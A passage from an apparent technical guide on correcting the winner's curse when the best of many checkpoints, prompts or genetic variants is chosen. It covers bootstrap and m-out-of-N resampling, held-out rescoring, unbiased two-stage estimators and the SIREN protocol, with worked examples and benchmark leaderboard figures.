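Shrinkage depends on an assumption about how the candidates' true accuracies are spread, and resampling is meant to avoid that assumption. The team repeats the selection on many artificial samples, measures how far each new winner's score on the artificial sample exceeds its original score, and subtracts the average excess from the real winner's score.

### Repeating the selection on the same data

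The bootstrap is a standard way to estimate how much a result would vary if someone collected the data again. It treats the sample as if it were the whole population and draws new samples from it. For the 20 checkpoints, it works as follows:

1. Draw 500 items at random from the selection set, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some items appear several times and others not at all. Keep all 20 checkpoints' results on every item drawn.
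2. Score the checkpoints on this resample and find the highest.
3. Subtract that checkpoint's original score from its score on the resample.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and average the differences.
5. Subtract the average from the original winner's score.

Suppose the seventh checkpoint originally scored 71.8% and comes first in one resample with 73.6%. The resample was drawn from the original 500 items, so the score on those items, 71.8%, serves as the checkpoint's true score, and the extra 1.8 points are luck. Averaging the winner's difference across resamples estimates how much luck usually adds to a winning score.

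The team doesn't need to estimate the correlation between checkpoints, because drawing whole items preserves it.

### From one location to the whole genome

Geneticists at first doubted that any correction could work. According to Forde and colleagues, Göring and co-authors argued in 2001 that accurate estimates required an independent sample. But setting aside part of the data to create that sample leaves fewer people for finding the effects. In 2005, Lei Sun and Shelley Bull proposed resampling instead.

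They drew families with replacement. A resample contains about 63% of the original families on average, and the remaining 37% can serve as an independent sample. In each resample, they found the location in the genome with the strongest result and estimated its effect twice, once from the families in the resample and once from those left out. The gap between the two estimates measures the bias from selection. They proposed three estimators:

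- The shrinkage estimator subtracts the average gap from the uncorrected estimate.
- The out-of-sample estimator is the average estimate from the families left out.
- The weighted estimator gives the out-of-sample estimate a weight of 0.632 and the uncorrected estimate the rest.

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2005), in *Resampling methods to reduce the selection bias in genetic effect estimation*, tested all three estimators on simulated families, where they knew the true effects. The shrinkage estimator had the least bias for false positives but corrected real effects too much, while the weighted estimator had the least bias for real effects but corrected false positives too little. They recommend shrinkage when the study had less than about a 20% chance of detecting the effect, and the weighted estimator otherwise. This advice is hard to follow because working out that chance requires knowing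 roughly how large the effect is.

These estimators corrected only the single strongest location. In 2011, Faye and co-authors extended the method to a whole ranked list. *Resampling to Address the Winner's Curse in Genetic Association Analysis* (Poirier, Faye and colleagues, 2015) gives the formula. To correct the estimate for the variant at rank k, it finds the variant that holds rank k in each resample, averages the gap between that variant's two estimates across resamples, and subtracts the average. It uses only resamples in which at least k variants pass the significance test, so it corrects ranking bias and threshold bias together.

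The formula also adjusts for the noisier estimates of rare variants compared with common ones, and for the fact that the people left out of a resample aren't independent of those in it. If a resample includes the people who make a variant look strong, the people left out will tend to make it look weak, which exaggerates the gap.

Poirier and colleagues applied the method to 1,361 people with type 1 diabetes and 1,213 variants. It reduced the estimated effects of the 15 variants most strongly associated with severe kidney disease by 43% to 81%. The estimated chance that a similar study would confirm the top variant fell from 90% to 35%. In simulations, the method improved the estimates for false positives and for effects that the study had a low or moderate chance of detecting, but tended to overcorrect the effects that were easiest to detect.

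*BR-squared*, by Sun, Dimitromanolakis and colleagues, describes software for this method and reports reductions of more than 50% in the estimated effects of many variants. A follow-up study needs four times as many people to detect an effect half as large, so some genetic findings may have failed to replicate only because the follow-up studies were too small.

Resampling corrects a clear winner very little. *The projack* (Zhou and Wright, 2015) reports odds ratios (where 1 means no effect) from a study of the skin disease psoriasis. The strongest variant had a z-statistic of 15.3, and its odds ratio fell only from 2.79 to 2.64 in the study's own follow-up sample of 10,000 people. The odds ratio of a variant with a z-statistic of 4.2 fell from 1.37 to 1.09. A variant as far ahead as the first will come top in almost every resample, so its average excess is close to zero.

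### A version for published results

Faye and co-authors' method needs each person's genetic data and at least 100 resamples. Forde and colleagues developed a faster version that uses only each variant's estimated effect and standard error. It is a parametric bootstrap, meaning that it draws new estimates from a formula instead of resampling people:

1. Divide each variant's estimated effect by its standard error to get a z-statistic, and sort the variants from highest to lowest.
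2. For each variant, draw one new estimate from a normal distribution centered on the original estimate, with the variant's own standard error as its standard deviation. Convert the new estimates to z-statistics.
3. Sort the variants again by their new z-statistics. For the variant now at rank k, subtract its original estimate from its new one and divide by its standard error. This is a rough estimate of the bias at rank k.
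4. Plot these biases against the original z-statistics, matching them by rank, and fit a smooth curve.
5. Read each variant's bias from the curve, multiply it by the variant's standard error, and subtract the result from the original estimate.

The method sets an estimate to zero if the correction would change its sign, and leaves it unchanged if the correction would make the effect larger. Forde and colleagues rarely needed either rule for significant variants.

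One draw per variant is enough because the curve averages over a million variants. A team with 20 checkpoints would have to repeat the draws thousands of times and average the bias at each rank. Step 2 draws each estimate independently, so the team should use the individual noise of 0.92 points. If it used the full standard error of 2.05 points, the method would subtract about 3.2 points from the winner instead of about 1.0.

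### Comparing the genetic methods

Forde and colleagues compared their bootstrap with conditional likelihood, empirical Bayes and FIQT. They simulated 100 data sets for each of eight kinds of genome scan. These covered every combination of two sample sizes (30,000 and 300,000 people), two levels of heritability (genes explaining 30% or 80% of the variation in the trait) and two proportions of variants with real effects (0.1% and 1%).

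The bootstrap was among the most consistent methods, and FIQT performed similarly. Conditional likelihood usually gave less accurate estimates than no correction, especially with 300,000 people, when there was less bias to remove. Two versions of empirical Bayes were the most consistent methods when the variants were independent.

The researchers also ran the UK Biobank test they had used for diabetes on body mass index (BMI) and height. They selected the significant variants in each half of the data in turn, corrected the estimates, and compared them with the estimates from the other half. Noise in the other half's estimates would make every method look less accurate than it is, so the researchers subtracted the average squared standard error of those estimates from the average squared difference between the two sets.

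The table shows the resulting mean squared errors for BMI and height, multiplied by 100,000. It leaves out diabetes, for which the significant variants represented only a few separate signals.

| Method | BMI, first half | BMI, second half | Height, first half | Height, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 65 | 148 | 142 | 206 |
| Conditional maximum | 167 | 162 | 457 | 408 |
| Conditional mean | 71 | 65 | 285 | 239 |
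| Average of those two | 108 | 103 | 355 | 303 |
| Empirical Bayes, straightened tails | 36 | 58 | 109 | 146 |
| Empirical Bayes, steadily falling tails | 33 | 58 | 116 | 141 |
| Parametric bootstrap | 33 | 57 | 111 | 148 |
| FIQT | 39 | 56 | 115 | 149 |

The conditional maximum was worse than no correction in all four tests, and the other two conditional estimators were worse in three.

The bootstrap reduced the mean squared error by 40.2% on average, the most of any method, but only by a tiny margin. The same calculation gives 40.0% for empirical Bayes with steadily falling tails, 39.4% for the version with straightened tails, and 37.2% for FIQT. These averages cover only two traits, so the order of the methods could easily change with a third. Forde and colleagues conclude that none of these methods has a clear advantage. The successful methods all use the full set of variants together.

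Conditional likelihood does better than the bootstrap when a cut-off is the only source of selection. Soave, Hayalioglu and Sun (2025), in *Winner’s curse in rare variant analysis*, simulated 2,000 studies of one group of rare variants whose average effect was 0.30. About a quarter of the studies reached significance, and their uncorrected estimates averaged 0.67. A bootstrap like Sun and Bull's reduced the average to 0.40, and conditional likelihood reduced it to 0.36. Conditional likelihood does not correct ranking bias, but there was none here because there was only one candidate.

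### Why the ordinary bootstrap corrects too little

When candidates are nearly equal, the bootstrap treats score differences caused by luck as real. Suppose the 20 checkpoints are equally good. Their original scores still differ because of noise in each score, so a checkpoint that was lucky the first time starts each resample with a lead and needs less new luck to win.

Each resample adds as much individual noise as the original scores already contained, so the variance doubles and the winner's expected lead over the average grows from 1.7 points to √2 × 1.7, or 2.4. Half of that lead comes from the new noise and half from the noise in the original scores. The bootstrap counts only the first half, so it estimates a bias of 1.2 points when the right answer is 1.7. More items would not solve the problem, because the false gaps and the new noise would shrink together.

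Zhou and Wright found a similar failure in genetics. They labeled 89 people at random as cases or controls, so no variant had a real effect and every corrected estimate should have averaged zero. The BR-squared software still gave considerably inflated effects for the top-ranked variants.

### Resampling fewer items

Xu and colleagues address this with an established variant, the m-out-of-N bootstrap, which draws only m of the N items. A smaller resample contains more noise, which can swamp the false gaps between equal models. The estimated bias is then too large for a test of N items, so the method scales it down. The adjustment for rank k is

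√(m/N) × average of (resample score − original score)

where each difference is for the model that holds rank k in that resample. The factor √(m/N) works because noise shrinks with the square root of the number of items. By default, m is N raised to the power 0.9, rounded down, which gives 268 for 500 items.

Xu and colleagues prove that the adjustment removes the main part of the bias as the number of items grows. The ordinary bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, and what remains after the adjustment shrinks faster. The proof requires four conditions:

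- The items are independent draws from one population, although different models' results on the same item can be correlated in any way.
- The pool of models is fixed.
- The models fall into tiers. All models in a tier have exactly the same true score, and the gaps between tiers stay the same size as the number of items grows.
- The resample size m grows too, but becomes a vanishing fraction of N.

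Under these conditions, the noise in a resample eventually becomes much larger than the false gaps within a tier and much smaller than the real gaps between tiers. Equal models then swap ranks at random, as they would on new items, while better models stay ahead of worse ones.

Real models are rarely exactly equal, and Xu and colleagues describe the tiers as an idealization. Also, 268 is not a vanishing fraction of 500. The proof therefore gives little assurance about checkpoints that differ by about as much as the noise. The table shows the average correction for the best of the 20 checkpoints at different resample sizes. The last column uses the true spread from the running example, a standard deviation of 1 point.

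| Items in each resample | Equally good checkpoints | Checkpoints that truly differ |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (ordinary bootstrap) | 1.2 points | 1.0 points |
| 268 | 1.4 points | 1.2 points |
| 77 | 1.6 points | 1.5 points |
| 22 | 1.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Correct value | 1.7 points | 1.2 points |

With very small resamples, the method treats all the checkpoints as equal, even if they aren't. The default happens to give almost exactly the right bias estimate for the example's true spread, but its estimate would be too small if the checkpoints were equal. Choosing the resample size m therefore again depends on how much the candidates really differ.

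Xu and colleagues know of no rule for choosing the resample size m that works in every case, so they compared sizes in simulations with 2 to 100 models. When true scores spanned two standard errors, every power from 0.4 to 0.9 gave a typical error within 8% of the best. When true scores spanned 15 standard errors, larger resamples did better, and the default was within 5% of the best. The default did badly only when all the models were equal, with a typical error about 50% above the best for 100 models.

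### Tests against held-out tasks and known scores

Xu and colleagues call their full method RULER, short for Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report. They tested its score adjustment on 14 benchmarks by randomly splitting each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times. They used one half to determine the ranking and the adjustment, and the other half to measure how good the top models really were.

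The adjustment cut the average error at rank 1 from 2.38 points to 0.73. Both figures are averages, over the 14 benchmarks, of the absolute value of each benchmark's average error. At ranks 2 to 5, the adjustment cut the error roughly in half. The uncorrected errors would be smaller on the full benchmarks, by a factor of about √2, because a full benchmark has twice as many tasks as each half.

The effect of the adjustment varied widely between benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, the average error fell from 1.96 points to 0.18. On the instruction-following part of LiveBench, where each half had only 25 tasks, it fell from 7.83 to 3.22, leaving much of the bias in place. The adjustment increased the average error at rank 1 on two benchmarks, both of which had leaders that were well ahead.

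Xu and colleagues tested their method on simulated leaderboards, where the true scores are known. They fitted a model of SWE-bench Verified in which each system has an ability and each task has a difficulty, then used it to generate 100 leaderboards, each with 173 systems and 472 tasks. They compared their method with three other corrections. One repeatedly ranks the systems on half the tasks and scores them on the other half, then scales the difference to the full number of tasks.

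| Correction | Winner's average overstatement | Winner's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 points | 1.97 points |
| Beta-binomial shrinkage | 1.10 points | 1.75 points |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 points | 1.62 points |
| Resampling fewer tasks | 0.21 points | 1.55 points |
| Repeated half-splits | 0.06 points | 1.64 points |

Repeated half-splits removed the most bias, but their corrections varied more from one leaderboard to the next, so the typical error was slightly larger. Beta-binomial shrinkage removed only 22% of the bias, probably because the many weak systems inflated its estimate of the spread in true scores.

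Resampling the same tasks can't reveal the noise that all the systems share, and even the best correction left a typical error of 1.55 points.

### Fourteen leaderboards

Xu and colleagues then applied RULER to the full benchmarks. The adjustment to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded 1 point on seven of the 14 benchmarks. The table shows six of them.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Adjusted top score | Models in top tier |
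|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.78% | 82.93% | 19 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.00% | 65.93% | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.67% | 71.17% | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.20% | 78.30% | 13 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.83% | 77.29% | 3 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.81% | 79.71% | 2 |

The size of the adjustment seems to depend much more on the number of tasks than on the number of models. The airline benchmark compares only seven models but has an adjustment of 3.07 points, while AlpacaEval 2 compares 208 and has an adjustment of 0.54.

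In the February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, two systems tied for first place with 79.2%. They came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the third-placed system came first in 26.4%. To form tiers, RULER finds the range covering the middle 80% of each system's resampled ranks. It then works down the leaderboard, adding systems to a tier as long as all their ranges share at least one rank. The top tier had 13 systems, whose ranges all included sixth place.

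The top score on this leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. Xu and colleagues estimate that the 2026 leaders' scores are 0.9 points too high, and seven of the 13 increases were smaller than that. Some of the seven may still have been real improvements. Each previous record was probably too high as well, so the bias in the gap between one record and the next should be smaller than the bias in either score.

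The estimates also depend on the resample size. On SWE-bench Verified, the adjustment for first place alone is 1.12 points with 268 tasks per resample and 1.91 with 12. Of the six sizes that Xu and colleagues tried, the default gives the smallest adjustment on all 14 benchmarks.

The assumption that tasks are independent is doubtful too, because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 software projects. When Xu and colleagues let all the tasks from a project vary together, the adjustment for first place hardly changed, rising from 1.12 points to 1.16, but the top tier shrank from 13 systems to four. On Tau2-Bench's telecom tasks, which fall into three groups, the same change raised the adjustment from 0.18 points to 1.05. Three groups are too few for a reliable estimate, but the result shows that the adjustment can depend on the assumption. The adjustments also cover only the models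 on the leaderboard, not versions that developers tried but never submitted.

### An adjustment for a rank, not a model

RULER estimates how much luck usually raises a first-placed model's score, but not how much it raised the current winner's. A model that won despite bad luck therefore gets the same deduction as one that won only by chance.

The adjustment belongs to a position in the ranking rather than to a particular model, which causes a problem when models tie. The two leaders of SWE-bench Verified are tied, so their order in the list is arbitrary, but the adjustment is 1.12 points for first place and about 0.68 for second. Subtracting 1.12 points from the system listed first would leave it with 78.1%, below the third-placed system's adjusted score of 78.2%. Xu and colleagues therefore average the adjustments over tied positions, which gives 0.90 points for both leaders. They also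 keep the models in their original order, even where the adjusted scores would change it.

The method overcorrects when the leader is clearly better than its rivals. Xu and colleagues simulated two models with independent results on 500 items. When their true accuracies were 50.0% and 50.5%, the winner's score was 1.23 points too high on average, and the method reduced the error to 0.22. When the true accuracies were 50% and 60%, the better model almost always won and the real bias was less than 0.01 points, but the method still subtracted 0.18. With only 41 items per resample, it subtracted 0.82, because the worse model won some of the resamples even though it would almost never win on the full test.

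How often the leader wins the resamples gives some warning that the adjustment may increase the error. The adjustment increased the average error at rank 1 on two benchmarks, the combined LiveBench results and the telecom tasks, where the leader came first in 99.0% and 94.3% of the full-benchmark resamples, respectively. When one model wins nearly every resample, its score probably needs little correction, and a small resample size is more likely to increase the error.

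## Scoring the winner on fresh data

All the corrections so far estimate how much luck the winning score contains. A team can avoid that estimate by scoring the winner again on held-out items. Because those items played no part in the choice, the new score equals the chosen checkpoint's true accuracy on average. This is true for any number of candidates, whether or not they are similar or equally good, and even if the team chose partly by intuition.

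The method works only if the new items come from the same population as the old ones. Related items must also stay on the same side of the split, because good luck with one passage of text would otherwise raise both scores. The team can use the held-out score only once. If it sees a disappointing result and goes back to pick another checkpoint, the held-out items become part of the selection set.

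Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, give similar advice to social scientists who use language models to label texts. They recommend exploring prompts, then selecting and evaluating them, and keeping a human-labeled set strictly held out. They also suggest setting a target accuracy in advance, so that researchers know when to stop refining the prompt.

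### Splitting 500 items in half

If the team has only its 500 items, it can choose among the 20 checkpoints on 250 of them and score the winner on the other 250. Choosing on half the items raises the individual noise in the choice from 0.92 to 1.30 points and lowers the chosen checkpoint's expected true accuracy from 71.4% to 71.1%. The held-out score has no bias, but its standard error is 2.9 points.

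The winner's original score on all 500 items has a typical error of about 2.3 points, including its bias, and correcting the score reduces that error to 2.0. The held-out score has a larger typical error than either. The table shows other ways of dividing the items.

| Items for choosing | Items for reporting | Expected true accuracy of the chosen checkpoint | Standard error of the reported score |
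|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 others | 70.8% | 2.3 points |
| 250 | 250 others | 71.1% | 2.9 points |
| 400 | 100 others | 71.3% | 4.5 points |
| 500 | 500 new ones | 71.4% | 2.0 points |

Noise affects the choice less than the reported score, because noise shared by the checkpoints cancels when the team compares them but remains in the score. Giving more items to the report makes the score more precise, but with only 100 items for choosing, the team picks a checkpoint that is 0.6 points worse on average. With 500 new items, the team gets the better checkpoint and a score about as accurate as the corrected one, without assuming anything about how much the checkpoints differ.

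### Replication in genetics

By May 2015, a public catalog listed about 2,000 genome scans and 14,609 significant associations, according to Jiang and Yu. Geneticists check a scan's results in a second group of people. They usually accept an association that the second study confirms, and often suspect a false positive when the study doesn't confirm it.

The second study also gives effect estimates that are free of the winner's curse. In the psoriasis study that Zhou and Wright discuss, all ten reported variants had weaker effects in the follow-up.

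Researchers who trust an overstated effect tend to make the follow-up study too small. Suppose the winning checkpoint appears to beat the current model by 2.5 points, but its true gain is 1.4. A team planning for 2.5 points would calculate that about 830 fresh items give it an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant gain in a one-sided test at the 5% level. The real chance would be about 40%, and raising it to 80% would take about 2,650 items.

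### Combining the first and second scores

A team that reports only the held-out score ignores what it learned from the first test. Pooling the two scores, each weighted by its precision, uses that information but also keeps part of the luck from the first test.

Bowden and Dudbridge (2009), in *Unbiased estimation of odds ratios*, adapted a method from clinical trials that removes this bias. They note that the first study alone cannot give an unbiased estimate of the top-ranked effect. With a second study, they start from its estimate, which is unbiased but noisy. They then consider all pairs of first and second estimates that would give the same pooled result and still rank this effect first, and average the second estimate across those pairs. This reduces the noise and keeps the estimate unbiased. Given the first study's ranking, no other unbiased estimate that uses both studies has a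 lower variance.

For the top candidate, let m be the pooled score, σ and τ the standard errors of the first and second scores, and c the first-test score below which the candidate would have lost first place. The estimate is

m − τ²/√(σ² + τ²) × φ(W)/Φ(W), where W = (m − c) × √(σ² + τ²)/σ²

If the candidates' errors are independent, c is the runner-up's score. *Accounting for selection and correlation* (Robertson, Prevost and Bowden, 2016) extends the method to correlated errors. For the 20 checkpoints, it gives the same adjustment used earlier for conditional intervals, which divides the winner's lead by 0.2 to find the cut-off.

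Suppose the winner scored 72.5% on the original 500 items and 70% on 100 fresh ones, for a pooled score of 72.1%. If the winner led the runner-up by one item in the first test, c is 71.5% and the estimate is 70.4%. If it led by three items, c is 69.5% and the estimate stays at 72.1%. The method removes the bias on average by making a large correction when the lead is narrow and almost none when it is clearer.

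A team that ignored the correlation would use the runner-up's score as the cut-off and estimate 69.3% for the three-item lead. In simulations with two candidates, Robertson and colleagues also found that ignoring a positive correlation made the estimates too low.

Zhong and Prentice's weighted average, which uses conditional likelihood, also combines the two studies. Bowden and Dudbridge compared the methods on ten variants from a type 1 diabetes scan of about 2,000 patients and 3,000 controls. The follow-up had 4,000 patients and 5,000 controls. The table gives the odds ratios for four of the variants. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect.

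| Rank in the first study | First study | Follow-up | Pooled | Zhong and Prentice | Bowden and Dudbridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.37 | 1.16 | 1.23 | 1.23 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| 5 | 1.27 | 1.08 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

All ten variants had smaller effects in the follow-up. Zhong and Prentice's method gave higher estimates than Bowden and Dudbridge's for all ten, probably because it corrects threshold bias but not ranking bias.

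Unbiased estimates can look odd in individual cases. In a similar comparison for Crohn's disease, the second-ranked variant had odds ratios of 1.38 and 1.34 in the two studies, but the unbiased estimate was higher than both, at 1.39. Bowden and Dudbridge explain that the first study's estimate was less inflated than expected for its rank.

These estimators suit a team that can run only a small second test, for example because people have to grade the answers. The team needs to run only the winner on the new items, but it must have chosen that winner by a fixed rule, and the items in both tests must be of the same kind. If the second test is large, using its score alone is simpler and nearly as precise. Forde and colleagues' software for genetic data includes corrections that use a replication study.

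Removing the bias also doesn't minimize the error. In Robertson and colleagues' simulations, the plain pooled estimate always had the lowest mean squared error and the second score alone had the highest. If typical error matters more to the team than bias, it could shrink the first score to 71.4% before pooling, which would give a pooled estimate of 71.1%. Shrinking would again rely on the assumption about how much the checkpoints really differ.

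### Splitting published results instead of people

Mendelian randomization uses genetic variants to estimate whether one trait causes another, for example whether a higher body mass index (BMI) causes diabetes. Researchers divide a variant's effect on diabetes by its effect on BMI. If they chose the variant because its effect on BMI looked large, the denominator is too big and the estimated causal effect is too small.

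The usual remedy is to choose the variants in a separate data set, which many researchers don't have. Forde, Hemani and Ferguson (2026), in *Simulated sample splitting approach to address biases due to instrument selection*, developed a way to simulate the split from published estimates and standard errors. In the simplest case, for an estimate b with standard error σ and a split into two equal halves, the method has four steps:

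1. Draw the first half's estimate, b₁, from a normal distribution with mean b and standard deviation σ.
2. Set the second half's estimate to b₂ = 2b − b₁, so that the two halves average to b.
3. Choose variants using b₁ and estimate the causal effect using b₂.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and average the results.

The split works because the simulated noise makes the halves independent. Over repeated studies, b₁ has variance 2σ², the same as an estimate from half the people. Its covariance with b₂ is 2σ² − 2σ² = 0. For normal quantities, zero covariance means independence, so luck in the first half has no effect on the second. The method therefore needs the original estimates to follow a normal distribution with known variances and correlations. When the same people supply the data for both traits, a further simulated split separates the two sets of estimates.

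The researchers tested the method by estimating the effect of BMI on itself, which must be 1. They ran 20 analyses, with about 166,000 people in each sample. The standard method gave an average estimate of 0.84, and none of its 95% intervals contained 1. Simulated splitting, combined with a method that allows for weakly associated variants, gave an average of 0.99, and 95% of its intervals contained 1.

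The method became unstable in simulated studies of 50,000 people. In one setting, only about ten variants passed the significance test in the full sample and about three in each simulated half. The researchers report unstable results with fewer than about 20 variants per split.

A team that has the item-by-item results does not need this method, because it can split the items instead. The method could help someone who has only published scores, provided they know the standard errors and the correlations between models, and the test has enough items for the normal approximation to be accurate.

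### Repeated splits and cross-fitting

The result of a single split depends on which items land in which half. Cross-fitting reduces this dependence. The team chooses a checkpoint on the first half and scores it on the second, then swaps the halves and averages the two held-out scores. In the running example, the average has a standard error of about 2.1 points instead of 2.9, because all 500 items contribute to it. Repeated splitting does the same with many random divisions, as in the half-split correction that Xu and colleagues tested on leaderboards.

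The best checkpoint may differ between the two halves, so the average no longer describes one particular checkpoint. It estimates how well a checkpoint chosen on 250 items performs, which is 71.1% in the example. If the team then uses the checkpoint that scored best on all 500 items, the estimate is about 0.2 points too low on average. The gap falls to less than 0.1 points if the team instead divides the items into five parts and uses each part in turn to score the checkpoint chosen on the other four.

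### Choosing a checkpoint on half the items

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, used repeated splits to measure the winner's curse in 75 real fine-tuning runs, most of them on mathematics, with 10 to 31 checkpoints each. For each run, they split the test items in half at random, chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half, and compared it with the final checkpoint on both halves. They then swapped the halves, and repeated the procedure for 200 random splits.

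The chosen checkpoint beat the final one by 1.33 points on the half of the items used to choose it, but by only 0.05 points on the other half, so nearly all of its apparent advantage was luck. The researchers call the difference same-item optimism. It is 1.29 points when calculated from unrounded figures, with a 95% interval from 1.01 to 1.59. The interval for the gain on unseen items runs from −0.22 to 0.34 points.

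Choosing and scoring on the full test sets gave the best checkpoint an apparent advantage of 0.97 points. If the advantage were pure luck, doubling the number of items should divide it by about 1.41, from 1.33 points to 0.94. The observed 0.97 is close to that, which also suggests that the advantage was mostly luck.

They also tried a selection rule that doesn't use the correct answers and instead picks the checkpoint that most often gives the checkpoints' most common answer. The gain over the final checkpoint was 0.28 points on the half used for selection and −0.03 on the other half. The optimism was smaller, at 0.31 points, but a team that chose checkpoints this way would still need fresh items to measure the gain.

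In a separate analysis of 60 mathematics runs, Chang and colleagues chose checkpoints on validation items and scored them on a separate test set. Choosing by accuracy on about 310 validation items instead of 32 raised test accuracy by 0.32 points. With the larger validation set, the chosen checkpoints scored only 0.01 points higher than the final ones, with an interval from −0.33 to 0.35. The final checkpoint may already have been one of the better ones in each run, so the results don't show that all the checkpoints were equally good.

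### SIREN: reporting the performance of a selection rule

Teams often use software to search for a good prompt, which makes the winner's curse harder to correct because the search may try many prompts and adapt to the test items. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a protocol called SIREN for reporting results after such a search:

1. Finish the search and freeze a shortlist. In their main experiments, this was the best six or ten prompts from a search that used 100 items.
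2. Run every prompt on the shortlist on a separate evaluation pool that the search never used.
3. Split this pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
4. Convert the prompts' scores on the scoring half into weights that add up to 1, and use these to average their held-out scores.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for ten random splits and average the results.
6. Calculate how much each item affects the final figure, both through the held-out scores and through the weights. Multiply these effects by random numbers from a normal distribution 2,000 times to see how much the figure would vary with a different set of items, and use that variation to calculate a confidence interval.

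The weight of a prompt with score s is proportional to exp(s/T), where T is a constant called the temperature. Smooth weights make the confidence interval more reliable when two prompts are nearly tied, because a small change in the scores changes the result only slightly. In simulations, 95% intervals contained the right value as little as 89.8% of the time when the method picked the winner of each split, and between 93.7% and 96.0% of the time when it used smooth weights.

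SIREN's figure is the expected accuracy of a prompt picked at random from the shortlist, using the weights as probabilities, not the accuracy of the winning prompt. The difference is large in the main experiments, which set T to 1 and measure scores as fractions between 0 and 1. A prompt that scores 10 points higher than another then gets a weight only exp(0.1), or 1.11, times as large, so the figure is close to a plain average of the shortlist. For the 20 checkpoints, SIREN with this setting would give about 70.0%, which is 1.4 points too low for the checkpoint the team would choose.

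Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN in 176 settings, which combined two MMLU-Pro subjects (mathematics and law), 11 open-weight models, two search methods and four search budgets. They first compared every reporting method with SIREN's target, the performance of the weighted rule. They then compared each method with its own target, such as the performance of a rule that always picks the top-scoring prompt. The table gives the average size of the error.

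| Reporting method | Error against SIREN's target | Error against its own target |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score on the whole pool | 1.85 points | 0.22 points |
| Winner of one split, scored on the other half | 1.67 points | 1.28 points |
| The same, averaged over ten splits | 1.30 points | 0.56 points |
| SIREN | 0.24 points | 0.24 points |

The middle column greatly overstates how well SIREN works for a team that plans to use the winning prompt. Most of the 1.85 points probably comes from a real difference between the best prompt and the shortlist average, not from luck. The choice of target also affects the answer to whether the search improved on the default prompt. Judged against SIREN's target, the highest score gave the right answer in 109 of the 176 settings and SIREN did in 167. When each was judged against its own target, both were right in 165.

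However, the 0.22-point figure in the last column probably understates the winner's curse, because the researchers treated the items in the pool as the whole population. Any luck the top prompt had on those items therefore counts as real ability.

A simulation with known true scores gives clearer evidence. With 500 items and 50 equally good prompts, the highest score was 4.29 points too high on average. Its ordinary 95% interval contained the true value only 49.3% of the time, compared with 94.4% for SIREN's interval. The comparison is fair because the prompts were equally good, so the weighted rule and the winning prompt had the same true accuracy.

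Nested cross-validation, the older method in machine learning, repeats the entire search on different parts of the data and scores each winner on the items left out. Zhang and colleagues tried it on the law questions with one model and had to run 20 complete searches. The winning prompts averaged 32.4% on the items left out, and SIREN's estimates from the same searches averaged 32.7%.

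## When a correction changes the choice and when it changes only the reported score

Shrinkage lowers the winning checkpoint's score from 72.5% to 71.4%, but it doesn't change which checkpoint wins. Every checkpoint keeps 54% of its distance from the group average, so the winner's lead over the runner-up gets smaller but doesn't disappear.

### Equal precision keeps the order

*Empirical Bayes Selection for Value Maximization* (2022) notes that when all estimates are equally noisy, the posterior mean (the expected true value given the data) rises with the observed score for any prior, not just a bell curve. With normal noise, the slope of the posterior mean against the score equals the variance of the true value given the score, divided by the noise variance. Neither variance can be negative, so a higher score never lowers the estimate. If a correction based on Tweedie's formula puts a lower-scoring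 checkpoint first, the team has estimated the density of the scores badly.

The top scorer is therefore the best bet, though it may not be a very good one. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026) gives the probability that one candidate truly beats another as

Φ((difference in posterior means) / √(sum of posterior variances))

In the running example, each checkpoint's posterior variance is 0.84/1.84, or 0.46. The winner has a 55% chance of being better than the runner-up if it leads by one item, 63% if it leads by three, and 87% if it leads by ten.

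A correction can change the order of the candidates if the team measured some more precisely than others or had reason to expect some to perform better.

### Scores from different numbers of items

Suppose prompt A scores 76% on 50 items and prompt B scores 74% on 1,000 different items. From past work, the team expects prompts like these to average 70%, with a true spread of 3 points.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
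|---|---|---|
| Score | 76% | 74% |
| Standard error | 6.0 points | 1.4 points |
| Shrinkage factor | 9/(9 + 36.5) = 0.20 | 9/(9 + 1.9) = 0.82 |
| Shrunk score | 71.2% | 73.3% |

The team should choose B, which has about a 76% chance of being truly better. If A's 50 items were among B's 1,000, the team should also compare the two prompts on those 50, because the shared noise would cancel.

A prompt tested on few items needs a very high raw score to compete after shrinkage. This table shows the raw score that shrinks to 73%, with the noise calculated at the expected accuracy of 70%. Calculating the noise from a prompt's own score would make a lucky high score look more precise than it is.

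| Test items | Score needed for an estimate of 73% |
|---|---|
| 50 | 87.0% |
| 100 | 80.0% |
| 200 | 76.5% |
| 1,000 | 73.7% |

A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online explainer, describes ten boxes of coins. One is known to hold 50. The other nine have noisy estimates, each equal to the true number plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The highest estimate is 60, but all nine boxes actually hold 45.

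The shrinkage method narrowly gets this right. The nine estimates average 48.6 and have a variance of 71.5. The dice account for 66.5 of that variance, so the shrinkage factor is 5.0/71.5, or 0.07. The estimate of 60 therefore shrinks to 49.4, below the 50 coins in the known box.

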